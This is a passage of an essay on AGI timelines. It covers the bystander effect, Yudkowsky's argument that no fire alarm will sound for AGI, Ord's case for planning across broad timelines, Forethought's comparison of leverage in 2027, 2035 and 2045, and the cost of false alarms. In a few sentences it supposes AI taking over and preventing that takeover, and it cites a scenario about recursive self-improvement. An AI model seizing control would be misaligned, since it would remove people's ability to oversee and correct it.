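Later research mostly supports the finding that company makes people less likely to act. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that Latané and Steve Nida reviewed the evidence in 1981 and found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, but fewer than 53% did in groups. More recent studies found that who the other people are also matters. For example, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more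 likely to step in if they were with other women, and less likely if they were with men.

The bystander effect seems to disappear when the danger is obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a 2011 review of many studies, which found that the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that bystanders stepped in during just over 90% of the public conflicts recorded by security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. One explanation is that a fight is clearly dangerous, whereas smoke might be steam. AI progress is more like the smoke, because experts disagree about what it means, so the newer research does little to weaken Yudkowsky's use of the experiment.

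The psychologist Daniel Stalder pointed out that a victim may still be more likely to get help when there are more bystanders, even if each is less likely to help. When he re-analysed the 1981 review, he found this was true in situations where the bystanders couldn't communicate much. If each of ten people has a 20% chance of calling an ambulance, there is an 89% chance that somebody calls one. This is less reassuring about AGI, because preparing for it takes governments, companies and many researchers, while one person can call an ambulance.

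### Why Yudkowsky expected no fire alarm

Yudkowsky observed that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He thought there would be no such alarm for AGI. People can dispute any sign short of AGI itself by arguing that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. So anyone who waits until it is socially safe to act will probably wait too long.

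He suggested a way to test whether uncertainty is what holds a person back. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, and imagine that everyone else agrees and considers it right to start preparing. If you would then act without hesitation, uncertainty about the date has little to do with why you hesitate today.

Even real fire alarms work less well than this argument assumes. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off an alarm while people were doing a dull task, half of them in a real room and half in a virtual copy of it. Of 50 people who were alone, 26 left. Only nine of 50 left when a companion ignored the alarm, but 38 of 50 did when the companion walked out. Fewer people left the virtual room overall, but a companion who ignored the alarm had less influence there, so the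 totals understate that influence in the real room. If the result carries over to AI, people may respond less to any particular sign than to seeing someone they respect take it seriously.

Yudkowsky also borrowed an example from Stuart Russell. Suppose astronomers pick up radio signals from space, spot a spaceship and calculate that it will land in thirty years. We would start thinking about it today. So even someone who is sure that AGI is thirty years away needs another reason to do nothing about it now.

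One possible reason to wait is that the work will be easier later, when researchers have better tools and know what kind of AI they are dealing with. Yudkowsky replied that somebody who had worked this out would have a schedule showing which jobs to start how many years before AGI arrives. Without one, they are probably procrastinating. The schedule also depends on how long the preparations take. With thirty years' notice, people can wait a while if the preparations take ten years, but they are already late if the preparations take forty.

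He had seen the same habit among his institute's donors and would-be donors. People who gave one year usually gave again the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advised people who meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they could think of, and to publish it even if it wasn't good enough.

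### Was ChatGPT the alarm?

Yudkowsky wrote five years before ChatGPT, which changed many people's minds. Ord reproduces a graph from the prediction site Metaculus, in which the average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Yudkowsky had imagined that shortly before AGI, doubters would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. ChatGPT removed that objection for many people, and almost four years later AGI still hadn't arrived by the standard of OpenAI's charter. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have underestimated how much a visible sign could make early dates respectable.

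But Yudkowsky was right that no sign would produce agreement, since informed forecasts still differ by decades. He thought a running AGI would be the one exception. Yet when the heads of two large companies announced in September 2026 that AGI was here, people disputed that too. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but as the mist thickens around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it.

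ChatGPT was therefore a stronger warning than earlier signs, but it wasn't a fire alarm. It prompted more people to act, though they haven't agreed on how urgent the danger is or what to do about it.

### Planning for early and late dates

Ord argued in 2026 that everyone should have a broad timeline because well-informed people disagree about when AGI will arrive. He advised people to plan for that whole range of dates instead of looking for the right one.

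People can misuse this uncertainty in two ways. Some, like the ministers Ord warned, pick whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Others wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't go away until the events have begun, when only hasty and blunt responses will be left. Scott Alexander's objection to treating total uncertainty as safety applies to both groups.

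Planning for the single most likely period is also a mistake. Ord worked out what Kokotajlo's distribution implies for American presidential terms:

| When transformative AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| The current term | 28% |
| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who prepared only for the next term, the likeliest, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

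Ord recommends that governments, universities and charities hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, since the world is least prepared for those. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this, and may even be betting on an early date. They could be neglecting how different the world might be by 2035. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035, today's leading companies might have collapsed, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have changed what voters want. Plans that depend on knowing the people who currently run AI companies and governments would then be much less useful.

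Some of the most valuable work also takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later, so Ord thinks it did thousands of times as much good as he could have done through his own giving.

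He uses a book as his main example. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time. If a late book is worthless, its expected value falls by only 20%. A five-year project therefore has to be 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as valuable as one that pays off immediately to be the better choice. The same calculation works for other timelines:

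| Chance that AI makes the book too late | Expected value left | How valuable the book must be, compared with a quick project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (Anna) | almost all | about the same |
| 13% (Ben) | 87% | 1.15 times |
| 20% (Ord) | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |

People often have one option that is several times better than their next best, so a one in five chance of being too late frequently won't change their decision. But someone who is 90% sure that AI will transform the world within five years should rarely start a book.

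The calculation leaves out another disadvantage of slow projects. Few people work on AI safety now, so an extra person may achieve more today than in ten years, when the field is bigger. If that made the quick project 50% more valuable, Ord's book would have to be about 1.9 times as good, instead of 1.25 times. He accepts that this effect sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. His rough guess is that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

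### Do early dates deserve most of the effort?

One reader agreed with Ord that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The reader also argued that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and it will be easier to see what would help because the world will look much as it does today. Work aimed at early dates should remain useful even if AGI comes late, whereas a project that needs fifteen years is little use if AGI arrives in three.

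Another reader doubted that specialists were preparing well even for the possibility that AGI arrives early. This reader thought they were putting a lot of effort into making AI safe and too little into slowing it down, although safety work is less likely to succeed if time is short.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early dates deserve priority. It compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A person choosing which one to plan for should consider how likely each is and how much good their work would do in it. The note examines only the second factor, which Forethought calls leverage.

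If AGI arrives later, people will have more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and others would probably be doing more by then too, so each extra person might matter less.

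The value of preventing a disaster also depends on what happens afterward. If people stop AI from taking over but a dictator then rules the world forever, they will have saved much less than they hoped. The note's two estimators, Mia and Will, each estimated the chance of a very good future in each scenario if AI didn't take over. They multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding serious failures in how people reflect on those values and compromise over them.

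| Scenario | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 2045 | 16% | 4.2% |

(The 2045 figures come from multiplying their published inputs. Forethought gives Mia's as 14%, which seems to be an arithmetical slip, and Will's as 4.3%.)

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. Reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. They see the main problem with 2027 as a greater danger of a few people seizing power during a sudden leap in AI, and the main problem with 2045 as a greater role for authoritarian countries.

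The figures deserve little confidence. Mia put the chance of having enough people with good values in the 2027 scenario at 57%, and Will put it at 16%. They admitted that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could have ranked 2027 first. More usefully, they argue that although an early date is more dangerous, work aimed at it won't necessarily do the most good.

They think experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on early dates, because if AGI comes soon there will be little time to train anybody else. Funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve what happens after a successful transition to advanced AI should tentatively focus on 2045.

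These recommendations leave out how likely each scenario is. Suppose an early scenario has a 10% chance and a later one has a 30% chance. Even if an hour spent preparing for the early scenario would do twice as much good if that scenario happened, its expected value would be 0.2 (10% × 2), compared with 0.3 (30% × 1) for an hour spent on the later one. The reader who replied to Ord gave early dates a much higher probability, which explains part of the disagreement about emphasis.

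### What false alarms cost

Fire alarms are useful even though most are false, because leaving a building takes only a few minutes. False warnings about AGI can do more harm, especially if people give a single date.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and several others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a company recklessly lets AI improve itself. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland later explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that they kept it because he thought it was still plausible and changing it would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. A critic answered that once 2027 had passed, many people would remember only that the authors were wrong.

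Ord expects this too. He says that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining. A fair judge would change their mind much less. Suppose Kokotajlo's distribution and Anna's seem equally likely to be right. He gives transformative AI a 28% chance during the current presidential term, and she gives it practically none. If the term ends without it, your confidence in his distribution should fall only from 50% to 42%. But the public may not make that calculation, and people who worry about AI could lose influence just when they need it. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and expect it before 2040, which is less memorable than a single year but harder to misunderstand.

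Repeated warnings also affect the people who believe them. In mid-2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that if the situation still felt basically the same in January 2028, people worried about AI should reconsider their focus on doom. The writer compared this to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The writer argued that fear helps people escape an immediate danger, such as a burning house, but exhausts them without helping when the danger unfolds over decades. The writer had heard people question whether it was ethical to have children, or say there was no point in saving for retirement. The writer also suggested that some of the fear came from old emotional pain, but admitted this would be hard to check.

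Several readers thought 2028 was too early to judge short timelines. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their view. Others expected the growth in computing power to slow around 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then, and one suggested 2032 or 2034 as a more reasonable time to reconsider. Another reader agreed about burnout but drew the opposite conclusion, that most people should relax now and work harder as the end approaches. That plan relies on people being able to tell when the end is near, which is the weakness Yudkowsky described.

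The readers were right that nobody should abandon a forecast because a date it never predicted has passed. But they didn't answer the point that acting on a forecast can hurt people even if the forecast is reasonable. If a 30-year-old stops saving for retirement at the end of 2026, Ben's timeline implies about a 33% chance that AGI still won't exist when they turn 65. They might need the money even if it does. Taking an early date seriously can justify changing jobs or starting urgent work, but someone with a broad timeline should still pay into a pension.
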